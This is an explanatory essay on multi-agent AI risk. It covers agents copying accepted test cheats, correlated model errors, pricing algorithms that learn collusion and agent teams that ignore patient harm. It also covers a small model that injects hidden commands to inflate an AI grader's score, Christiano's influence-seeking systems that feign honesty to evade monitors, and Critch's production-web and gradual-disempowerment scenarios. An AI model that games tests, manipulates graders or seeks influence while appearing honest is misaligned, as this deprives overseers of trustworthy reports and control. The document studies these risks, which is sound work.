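However, the cheating stopped when these networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The tendency seems to depend mostly on what the agent can still see, so clearing or correcting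 shared records might help a lot. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop it from spreading.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so contagion is not inevitable, and training may be able to prevent it. The experiments don't establish how often cheating would start in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But a developer that had only tested Luna alone could have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and missed how easily it rose to 94%. The developer wouldn't have needed a large network to find this out, because in many of the experiments Vaid just gave an agent a file with a cheat already in it.

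### A million decisions

Suppose that AI systems make a million decisions a day, and that each one is acceptable with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are acceptable is

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 4 × 10^−44,

or about 4 in 10^44. For practical purposes, a day without errors will never happen.

This means only that some errors are nearly certain. The expected number is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 a day, and on nearly every day the total will be between 70 and 130. Most would probably be small mistakes that someone can correct, such as a misfiled invoice or a refund to the wrong customer. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for about $24 million, though nobody had to buy it. The calculation would imply catastrophe only if a single error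 could cause one and nothing afterwards could stop it.

Correlation between errors changes the result even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose that copies of one model make all million decisions, and that on one day in 10,000 something triggers a flaw they share. Each decision still has a 0.9999 chance of being acceptable, but now there are no errors on 9,999 days and a million on the remaining one. An organisation with enough staff to correct 1,000 errors a day could cope with independent errors indefinitely, but the shared flaw would overwhelm it on the first day it appeared. The organisation would also have little warning, because 10,000 days is about 27 years and there would be no errors until the flaw appeared.

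Real systems lie between these extremes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports a study of over 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and using models from different companies did not remove it. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a good trick question also leads people to the same wrong answer. Whatever the cause, shared errors make a second model less useful as a second opinion.

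Shared errors are especially hard to notice because they look like agreement. If five agents miss the same flaw in a contract and all approve it, a manager will probably take this as good evidence that the contract is sound. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign, and adding checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or human review. Safety measures can also share errors. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, but expect them to be robust only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Layers that all use similar language models may not meet that condition.

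### Harm to third parties

Someone will want to fix correlated failures, but a harm is harder to stop when it comes from systems working well for their owners. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied a simple case, a simulated market in which pricing algorithms competed for customers.

In the basic version there were two firms, each with an algorithm that chose one of 15 prices in every round and remembered both firms' prices from the round before. The algorithm kept a table of how much profit it could expect in the long run from each price in each situation, with 3,375 entries in all. After each round it updated one entry:

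new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × highest estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ determines how much future profit counts. The algorithms picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimated profit. They could not communicate, and they started with no information about the market and no instruction to cooperate.

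The algorithms learned to keep prices high anyway. Their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the level of a perfect monopoly. If each firm would have earned $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly pricing, each algorithm would have earned $170 to $190. The effect was weaker with more competitors, but still substantial with three or four firms.

High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues examined what kept prices high. When one algorithm cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. The threat of it should matter less to an algorithm that gives less weight to future profits. When the researchers lowered that weight, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the monopoly gain to 16%.

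The study's main weakness is that the algorithms learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or less than 20 months at one a minute. Prices began to rise well before the end, however. Research on German petrol stations, cited by Hammond and colleagues, also offers some evidence from a real market. The stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. This fits the simulation but does not prove that the software had learned the same strategy.

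Testing whether each algorithm does what its owner wants would not reveal this problem, because the owner wants higher profits. Drivers pay for those profits, and no algorithm in the market acts for them. Competition law offers them limited help because it mostly targets explicit agreements between firms, and these firms have not made one.

### When no agent checks the whole

Since the 1960s psychologists have studied the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A common explanation, called diffusion of responsibility, is that each person feels less obliged to act because someone else could. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the bystander effect in AI agents. They gave the same software task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, running on the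 same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. So the agents had to choose between saving money and saving patients, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether teams chose differently from single agents.

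Programs built by teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs the same model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, and a team's good result on one task would have been a poor guide to its result on the other.

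To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on patient data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem and ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but statistically adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

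This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it has two weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same analysis consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's code, with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Neither remedy closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Making one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better. The best results came when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements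 before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams of every model back to about the level of a single agent.

The likely reason is that agents learn in training to stay within their instructions. This is usually good, since few people want an agent that rewrites a colleague's work whenever it disagrees. But in a team it can mean that no agent is allowed to fix a problem that falls between two jobs, unless the team has a safety lead with that permission. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which a hospital with a fixed budget might dispute. Still, a safety lead is easy to add, and a company could try it without waiting for better models.

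### Testing agents together

Hammond and colleagues want evaluators to test groups of agents before release. A developer can easily test its own models together, but agents from different companies will also interact, and companies may be reluctant to share unreleased products with rivals. Government AI safety institutes could arrange joint tests.

Evaluators also need to vary what an agent believes about its situation. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model (Llama 2 7B Chat) on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models with hidden commands. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. When it believed that another model would score the review, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and sometimes got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when it believed that a person would score the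 review. The model was weak by current standards and had been trained on descriptions of the trick, so the 4% rate is weak evidence about frontier models. But the experiment shows that a test with human graders can miss behaviour that appears only when a model deals with another model.

Some group behaviour also takes time to develop. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms began by choosing prices at random, so an evaluator who stopped the simulation after a few thousand rounds would have seen no sign of collusion.

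## Competition that no participant controls

Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms harmed customers by learning to compete less. Fierce competition can also be dangerous if it pushes firms and governments to hand decisions to AI faster than any of them would like. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch wrote two of the best-known accounts of how such competition could end in catastrophe. They agree on much of how it would happen, but not on whether it could happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

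### Getting what people measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described two ways AI could fail if developers haven't learned to make AI systems try to do what people intend. He doubted that it would instead fail through one malicious system that takes its makers by surprise.

One of them starts from goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to use trial and error to get better at helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick result to check. Reducing reported crime is also easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing what they actually control.

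People already pursue measurable goals more effectively than others. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search far more strategies than a person can. Suppose a city rewards its police for reducing complaints. The police could treat people better or make complaints harder to file. An AI system could find many more ways of doing both, and the city couldn't tell from the number of complaints which of the two it was doing.

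For a while, people could notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to design the corrections, which they would judge by yet another measure. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", expects people to keep getting richer for some time, so informed observers would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that stopped to fix the problem would fall behind economically and militarily.

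The economist Robin Hanson criticised Christiano's story in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. According to *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, he considers it an agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to do what you want. Economists have models of how much employers lose to this problem, so they may be able to test how plausible the story is. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, since shareholders have long relied on managers who know more than they do, and most have not lost everything. But shareholders can replace a bad manager with another person of similar ability, and they usually find out eventually if someone has cheated them, whereas people in Christiano's story might never find out.

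### Systems that seek influence

In Christiano's other route to failure, AI systems try to gain influence. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score. A system that sought influence would score well too, because good work is a sensible way to earn more responsibility.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and only a few match what its developers intended, so such systems could be common. But training changes a model gradually, and the model might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

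Selecting against influence-seeking AI systems could backfire. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest, an influence-seeking system could gain influence by seeming honest. Monitors would have to be at least as sophisticated as the systems they watched, so they would probably be AI systems too, and training could also make them seek influence.

Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as doing so served their interests. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might change that. A few automated systems would fail, the disruption would push others into conditions unlike their training, and people would no longer be able to manage without these systems. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from securing their own position than from cooperating. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", although it could also happen quietly,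 for example if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it. A society that promptly corrected every small failure might get no larger warning before this happened.

The same selection can happen across an economy. Engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it grows faster are selecting for whatever makes it grow, which could include a tendency to seek influence.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

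*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on the process of competition more than on the systems competing. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can be at the front choosing the route.

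It can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave the group. Critch suspects that some AI risks are similar. Aligning or shutting down one company's systems might not stop the process, and could even be harder than changing the conditions all companies compete under.

Some of these processes are useful. Critch supports a proposal for market-like competition to develop better ways of regulating AI. He also wants AI developers to learn from organisations with very good safety records, whose routines keep working as staff come and go.

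### The production web

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers. It analyses a company's cash flow, work and communications, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle disputes. Companies that use it heavily do better, so others have to use it too, and some automate the job of chief executive.

The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and begin to trade mostly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it to run. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous payoffs.

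Customers benefit because goods are cheap and plentiful, but nobody fully understands what the companies are trying to do. Each one roughly maximises production in its industry, but its real objectives are encoded in a large network of numbers that developers tuned, early on, to whatever made businesses productive. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to examine. The courts are not much help either, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and prices are low.

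Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer gain anything by keeping people happy. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can't survive.

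Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, until stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade a new digital currency start covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. Competition to produce faster leads to the same ending in every version.

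The variations explain the concept well, but they are weak evidence that real competition would lead to the same outcome. They show only that Critch can imagine several routes to it. Kulveit and colleagues later made a broader argument that covers culture and the state as well as companies.

### What the argument assumes

The story depends on six assumptions:

1. AI can do nearly all the work of running a company, including management and engineering.
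2. Companies that automate more grow faster, by enough to force others to follow.
3. Keeping people in control slows a company down.
4. Companies and governments fail to agree on a slower pace.
5. Automated companies end up using their resources in ways that don't benefit people.
6. By the time people recognise the problem, they can't reverse it.

The assumption about AI's abilities is easier to believe now than it was in 2021, although AI hasn't replaced managers wholesale. The assumption about growth is probably too strong as a general rule. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, especially if they have few rivals, and customers sometimes refuse to deal with machines. Such friction would slow the process and give governments more time to respond.

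Christiano largely accepts that the change could become irreversible. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he argued that once automated systems are much more powerful than people, anyone who wanted to go back would have no alternative to those systems, and the systems could stop the attempt. He and Critch mostly disagree about what automated companies would do with their resources and how much it costs to keep people in control.

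### Why would an aligned firm stop helping its owners?

When Critch published the story, Christiano agreed that competition would lead companies to automate and invest heavily, but he asked why this would hurt their shareholders. He argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its owners would automate just as fully, join the same network and produce just as efficiently, and would then have more to give its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity. If its AI saw a disaster coming, the AI would explain this to the board.

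Critch replied that the board might have told the AI not to wait. In this scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the directors regularly and adjusts its plans to their wishes. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the directors ask for fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

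Suppose two companies are each worth 10 to their owners if both keep the meetings and 6 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it is worth 12 and the other 3. Each board does better by dropping the meetings whatever the other does (12 instead of 10, or 6 instead of 3), so both companies end up worth 6 instead of 10.

Christiano didn't accept that an AI like this was aligned. He considered it a standard example of misalignment for an AI to keep its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they really want. An aligned AI would keep trying to do what the directors wanted when they weren't checking.

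Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two might be imagining different meetings. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI was close to aligned, and the board gave up an easy safeguard to save time. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort of training it, Christiano's description fits better. Which case applies probably depends on the company, since a decision about delivery routes is easier to review than one about a ten-year research programme.

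Christiano also published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which society handles AI more competently than he expects, but alignment is harder and the outcome is still worse than he expects. He regards every machine in the story as misaligned, so in his view good institutions would not necessarily make up for a failure of alignment.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

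Critch thinks it is dangerous to treat alignment as something an AI system either has or lacks. A system that is very nearly aligned may be good enough for one decision but not for a million, as in the earlier calculation.

People could correct most mistakes that are unrelated, but competition could push mistakes in the same direction, so that they add up. If every compromise favours speed, and each year's compromises reduce the match between a company's conduct and its owners' wishes by 2%, only about half of that match will remain after 35 years.

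Christiano is willing to describe alignment as a matter of degree, but he thinks the systems in the production web have very little of it, because they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care. Critch agrees that the systems are badly misaligned by the end. He thinks they became misaligned through a series of concessions that each board approved while wishing everyone else would stop making them.

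Critch and Christiano disagree largely about how companies would use better alignment methods. Critch expects companies to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give its buyer an advantage, though human survival may require much more reliability than that. Christiano expects good methods to prevent most of the decline, because few owners would knowingly choose an AI that stopped serving their interests.

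### What human values cost a competitor

If keeping human values is cheap, competition will take a long time to eliminate the companies that keep them. Suppose several owners start with the same wealth, each earns a yearly return *r*, and each reinvests a share *s* of that return. After *t* years, an owner's wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + *s* × *r*)^*t*.

At a 10% annual return, an owner who reinvests everything has 1.10^100 ≈ 13,781 times their starting wealth after a century. One who reinvests 99% of the return has 1.099^100 ≈ 12,583 times, so the first owner ends up only about 10% ahead. But an owner who reinvests 70% has 1.07^100 ≈ 868 times, so the first owner ends up with about 16 times as much.

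Christiano thinks that the cost of keeping human values is extremely low, closer to 1% than to 30%. At a 10% return, an owner who started with $1 million and spent 1% of the returns would spend $1,000 in the first year and about $12.6 million a year by the end of the century. Christiano estimated that someone who saves 95% when the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. At the same 10% return, the formula gives a loss of only about 30%, which makes his case a little stronger.

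The cost of supporting people also does not have to rise with wealth. Suppose it takes 30% of an owner's returns in the first year and then stays the same in dollars. A rival who spends nothing on people ends the century about 43% richer, rather than 16 times as rich, because the fixed cost soon becomes tiny compared with the returns.

Human control is different, because it takes time as well as money. If waiting for approval cuts a company's return from 10% to 7%, the company falls behind as fast as the owner who reinvests 70%, and the loss doesn't shrink as the company grows. Critch agrees that supporting people is cheap in the long run, but he worries about the early years of automation, when companies that ignore human values might pull ahead quickly and others might copy them to keep up. Christiano asked why those companies would have an advantage, and the two did not settle the question.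 One plausible answer is that they wouldn't have to wait for human approval, though an aligned AI that needed little supervision would largely remove that advantage.

Higher returns make the differences appear sooner:

| Yearly return | Lead over an owner who reinvests 99%, after 100 years | Lead over an owner who reinvests 70%, after 100 years | Years until the 70% owner is 16 times behind |
|---|---|---|---|
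| 5% | 5% | 4 times | 193 |
| 10% | 10% | 16 times | 100 |
| 30% | 26% | 1,300 times | 39 |
| 100% | 65% | 11 million times | 17 |

If AI made wealth double every year, an owner who reinvested 70% of returns would after 17 years have one-sixteenth the wealth of an owner who reinvested everything, which leaves little time to negotiate. But for the same total growth, faster returns would not make a small difference in reinvestment matter more. By the time the wealth of an owner who reinvests everything has grown 10,000-fold, the lead over an owner who reinvests 99% is about 9% at a 10% annual return and 7% at a 100% return.

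The formula leaves out taxes and war. Christiano expects both to matter more than differences in saving, since taxes typically move a good deal of wealth from people who save a lot to people who save less, and people can lose everything in a war. The formula also assumes that owners can spend their wealth when they want to, which they couldn't if their AI refused to hand it over.

### Rivals that have nothing to gain from a deal

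The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), argues that people often confuse two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement can help them both. But some competitors, which Carlsmith calls locusts, might want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Nobody can offer them anything that would persuade them to slow down, because they like the race.

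Most competitors with bad aims would not have this advantage. Someone who wants to make people happy can gather resources the same way as someone who wants to make paperclips, then use them differently. The strategy-stealing assumption is the idea that this always works. Locusts are a possible exception because they never stop gathering resources to use them for something else. Other exceptions could arise if good agents refuse to lie or have to protect fragile human bodies.

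The boards in Critch's reply are in an arms race, since all of them would like to slow down. But he also expects that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources will outcompete those that care about, say, good relationships between parents and children. An agreement would have to come before the resource-seeking organisations were strong enough to ignore it. After that, people would have to restrict them by force. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restriction on this kind of competition, but the prospect frightens him because the powers needed to enforce it could also support a totalitarian state.

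Beren Millidge is less worried about what competition does to values. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points out that human values came from intense competition for survival. This is a good reason to doubt that competition always removes everything except the desire to grow. However, that competition produced values suited to creatures who needed one another. Competing AI companies might become honest and loyal towards useful partners and still be indifferent to people.

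### Who should do the research on bargaining?

Critch wants more researchers to study how companies and governments that use AI could reach agreements and keep them. He argues that technology companies already have strong commercial incentives to make AI do what their customers want, so an additional researcher can do more good elsewhere. He recommends work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by interacting with one another, and on cooperative AI, a field that Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers helped define. He also wants to know how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what would convince its members that a new way of dealing with one another was more cooperative.

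In the example with two companies, the boards could agree to a penalty. Suppose an outside auditor checks that each company's AI still meets with the directors, and a company that drops the meetings loses 4. If only one company drops them, it now gets 8 instead of 12, less than the 10 it would get by keeping them. If the other company has already dropped them, a company that does the same gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by keeping them. Both boards therefore keep the meetings. The difficult part is designing an audit that neither company can fool and a penalty that neither can escape.

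Critch's priorities partly reflect his risk estimates. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology in a race that ended in human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%. These are personal judgments, and he said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years.

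Christiano doubted that the market would provide enough alignment research. Customers may be satisfied with a system that only appears to do a good job, and a research field can't grow quickly when the need becomes urgent. He was also sceptical of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch favoured, and more interested in helping existing institutions coordinate.

Others in the discussion objected that aligned AI systems could do the research on bargaining themselves. Systems that did what their owners wanted would warn both owners and governments about a destructive race, design an agreement and negotiate it with one another. Few parties would have to agree, because a handful of powers control most of the world's economy, and those powers would have as much reason to avoid extinction as they have had to avoid nuclear war.

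The objection is strong, but a warning may not be enough. In Critch's reply to Christiano, the AI warns the directors, but they go ahead because they can't trust their rivals to wait. AI systems might also become good at engineering before they become good at bargaining. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use automated threats of total retaliation to deter attacks, and one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. An aligned but overconfident AI adviser could recommend such a threat in good faith, although an AI powerful enough to run a country's defences should be fairly good at predicting the danger. Companies' AI systems could also strike bargains that harm outsiders, as the pricing algorithms did, unless someone (perhaps an AI representative for each person) negotiated on the outsiders' behalf.

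AI could probably work out the technical details of an agreement faster than people could. It would have more trouble supplying what the agreement needs beforehand, such as an exemption from competition law that lets rivals agree on safety, or auditors whom both sides already trust. One person who wanted to leave the technical work to AI also thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing it.

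## Human influence that depends on being needed

The companies in Critch's production web stop keeping people happy once they no longer gain anything by it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture and the state as well as the economy. They call these societal systems, meaning large human institutions that shape what happens to everyone. Their argument consists of six claims:

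1. Societal systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
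4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, humanity permanently loses its influence over its own future, which would be an existential catastrophe.

People influence societal systems through explicit control, which consists of deliberate acts, and through implicit alignment, the tendency of these systems to serve people because they need people. Patients exercise explicit control over a hospital when they complain or go elsewhere. Nurses have influence through implicit alignment, because the hospital would close without them and so has to treat them tolerably and listen when they call a schedule dangerous. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook, since no large society has ever had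 to do without it. In an online discussion of the argument, one participant pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and attributed this to their needing those citizens.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose both kinds of influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without anyone planning to seize power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. Disempowerment could therefore begin while people still hold their jobs, as important work drifts away from those values.

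### The economy

Companies serve people because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of economic output, and more than half of output goes to workers as pay. The explicit control people have over the economy through their spending therefore depends largely on implicit alignment, which comes from companies' need for workers, because wages pay for most purchases.

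Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers earn $60 and owners $40. Companies compete mainly for the workers' money, so they build ordinary houses and sell cheap food. If AI takes over three-quarters of the work and the owners keep what it earns, workers get $15 and owners $85. Companies can still profit from selling food, but they can earn much more by producing what the owners want, which may be more data centres.

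Employees can also influence companies by striking, resigning, or telling a journalist that their employer dumps chemicals in a river. Dumping saves money whether people or AI systems do the work, but a company without human staff has nobody to refuse or report it, unless developers have trained its AI systems to object.

### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can be. A movement that persuaded its members to stop eating would die out with them. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises much of the gradual disempowerment argument but calls this a great point. Cultures that survived had to keep people alive and economically productive. Once machines do the work, that constraint disappears, and a group that thought humanity should die out could compete just as well as other groups.

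People explicitly control culture by choosing what to read, watch, believe and repeat. If AI produced nearly all culture, people would still choose, but mostly from options that no person had made. AI systems might also exchange a growing body of ideas that people rarely see.

### The state

A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and each of these gives them some power over it. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because commanders of special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might have obeyed the order. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become much less responsive once AI rather than their citizens drives economic growth.

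Countries that live largely off oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial preview of how a state might treat people it needs less. Some Gulf monarchies support their citizens generously but do not let them vote the government out. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. A state can evidently stop relying on ordinary taxes and remain a democracy, at least if its institutions are strong beforehand. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't tell from its example what would happen in a state that didn't need them at all.

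Elections could continue in such a state, but voters control a government only as far as politicians control what it does. Kulveit and colleagues, quoted by Davidson, predict that politicians will increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". They also think officials might come to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk. Davidson replies that this view may be reasonable if AI is far more competent, and compares human officials in that situation to ten-year-olds making big decisions. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because children depend entirely on adults who already care about them.

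### A rich society that cannot change course

Relative disempowerment means that people lose influence compared with the AI-run systems around them, though they may become richer. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer protect themselves or reliably meet their basic needs.

Suppose AI systems run a country's companies and ministries, and every citizen receives excellent medical care and the equivalent of $200,000 a year. These people are not absolutely disempowered, because their living standards are very high. Whether they are relatively disempowered depends on whether they can still change important things. For example, 80% of them might vote to turn a tenth of the land used for data centres back into farms. If the ministries carry this out, people have only delegated the daily work. But people have lost control of the country's direction if the ministries' systems report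 that the change is impossible, nobody can check the report, and the companies threaten to move abroad until parliament gives up.

People who lose influence might still regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and the rules. One failed vote would therefore be a warning. Disempowerment would be permanent only if no one could still retrain the AI systems, replace them or run the government ministries without them.

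Wealth also protects people less than it seems to. If companies bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold while payments to citizens only double, comfortable people can become poor without anyone deciding to harm them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their more extreme scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm", which farmers feed and shelter only while it is profitable.

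Some people would not mind losing influence. One participant in the online discussion of Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that sophisticated AI systems might deserve control over the future just as human children do. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Either could be right about a particular handover. But a society cannot undo a permanent handover that turns out to be a mistake, which is a strong reason to keep the arrangement reversible.

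### Mutual reinforcement and the shifted burden

Losses of human influence in one system can spread to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that make automation cheaper. News and entertainment that present human managers as reckless can make those laws popular. The laws then increase the company's profits, which can fund more lobbying.

Davidson asks why the links should not work the other way. The three systems start out serving people reasonably well, so perhaps each will keep the others in order. A simple model helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose AI directly removes *d* points of human influence from each system, and each system also loses *k* points for every point that the other two lose on average. If *x* is the total loss in each system, then

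*x* = *d* + *k* × *x*, so *x* = *d* / (1 − *k*).

With a direct loss of 10 points and *k* at 0.5, each system ends up losing 20 points. With *k* at 0.8 it loses 50, and at 1 or above the losses continue until no influence remains. In this model, reinforcement always increases the losses, but they run away only if the links are strong. Kulveit and colleagues show that the links exist, but showing that they are that strong is much harder.

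One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that culture could change first. This author worries most about a version in which the public becomes convinced that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition might encourage this cultural shift even while people still held most of the wealth.

Attempts to repair one system can also make people more dependent on another. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could keep people comfortable and preserve their power as consumers, but they would then depend on the state for the protection the economy used to provide, just as the state comes to need them less. Without wages, even people who dislike the government would have to rely on it to keep paying them.

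Davidson doubted that the state would matter more than it does now, since wages and property already depend on courts and police. A colleague replied on Kulveit's behalf that people who lose their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems right, because work gives people a source of security that does not depend on owning anything.

Davidson also suggests that the state could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly interest. People would then have an income without a new act of redistribution every year. This would be safer than an annual payment, because a hostile government would have to confiscate what people already owned instead of letting the payments lapse. The scheme would still need courts that protected the accounts and an army that didn't overrule the courts.

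### If people still own everything

The weakest part of the economic argument is the step from losing wages to losing economic power. Davidson expects the money that companies save on wages to go to the people who own them. He sees no reason why competition would make AI systems owners themselves. A person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible without supervision, and still keep the money.

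Even if AI systems did earn wages, he expects those wages to be low. Developers can copy an AI worker as long as there is a chip to run it on, so the copies would compete until each earned little more than the cost of its computing and had almost nothing left to save. If they somehow earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people. Critics pointed out that competition also squeezes companies, yet some of them earn more than their costs and invest the rest. They also warned that an AI system could disguise its consumption as a business expense, which a tax office would struggle to detect.

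If Davidson is right, people as a group keep their wealth, but most of them don't share in it. A small fraction of humanity owns most capital and would receive nearly all income once labour had no value. The state would no longer need ordinary citizens either. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people. He guesses that this or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times as likely as a future in which developers solve alignment but everyone still loses power. Markets and automation could concentrate power in this way without a coup.

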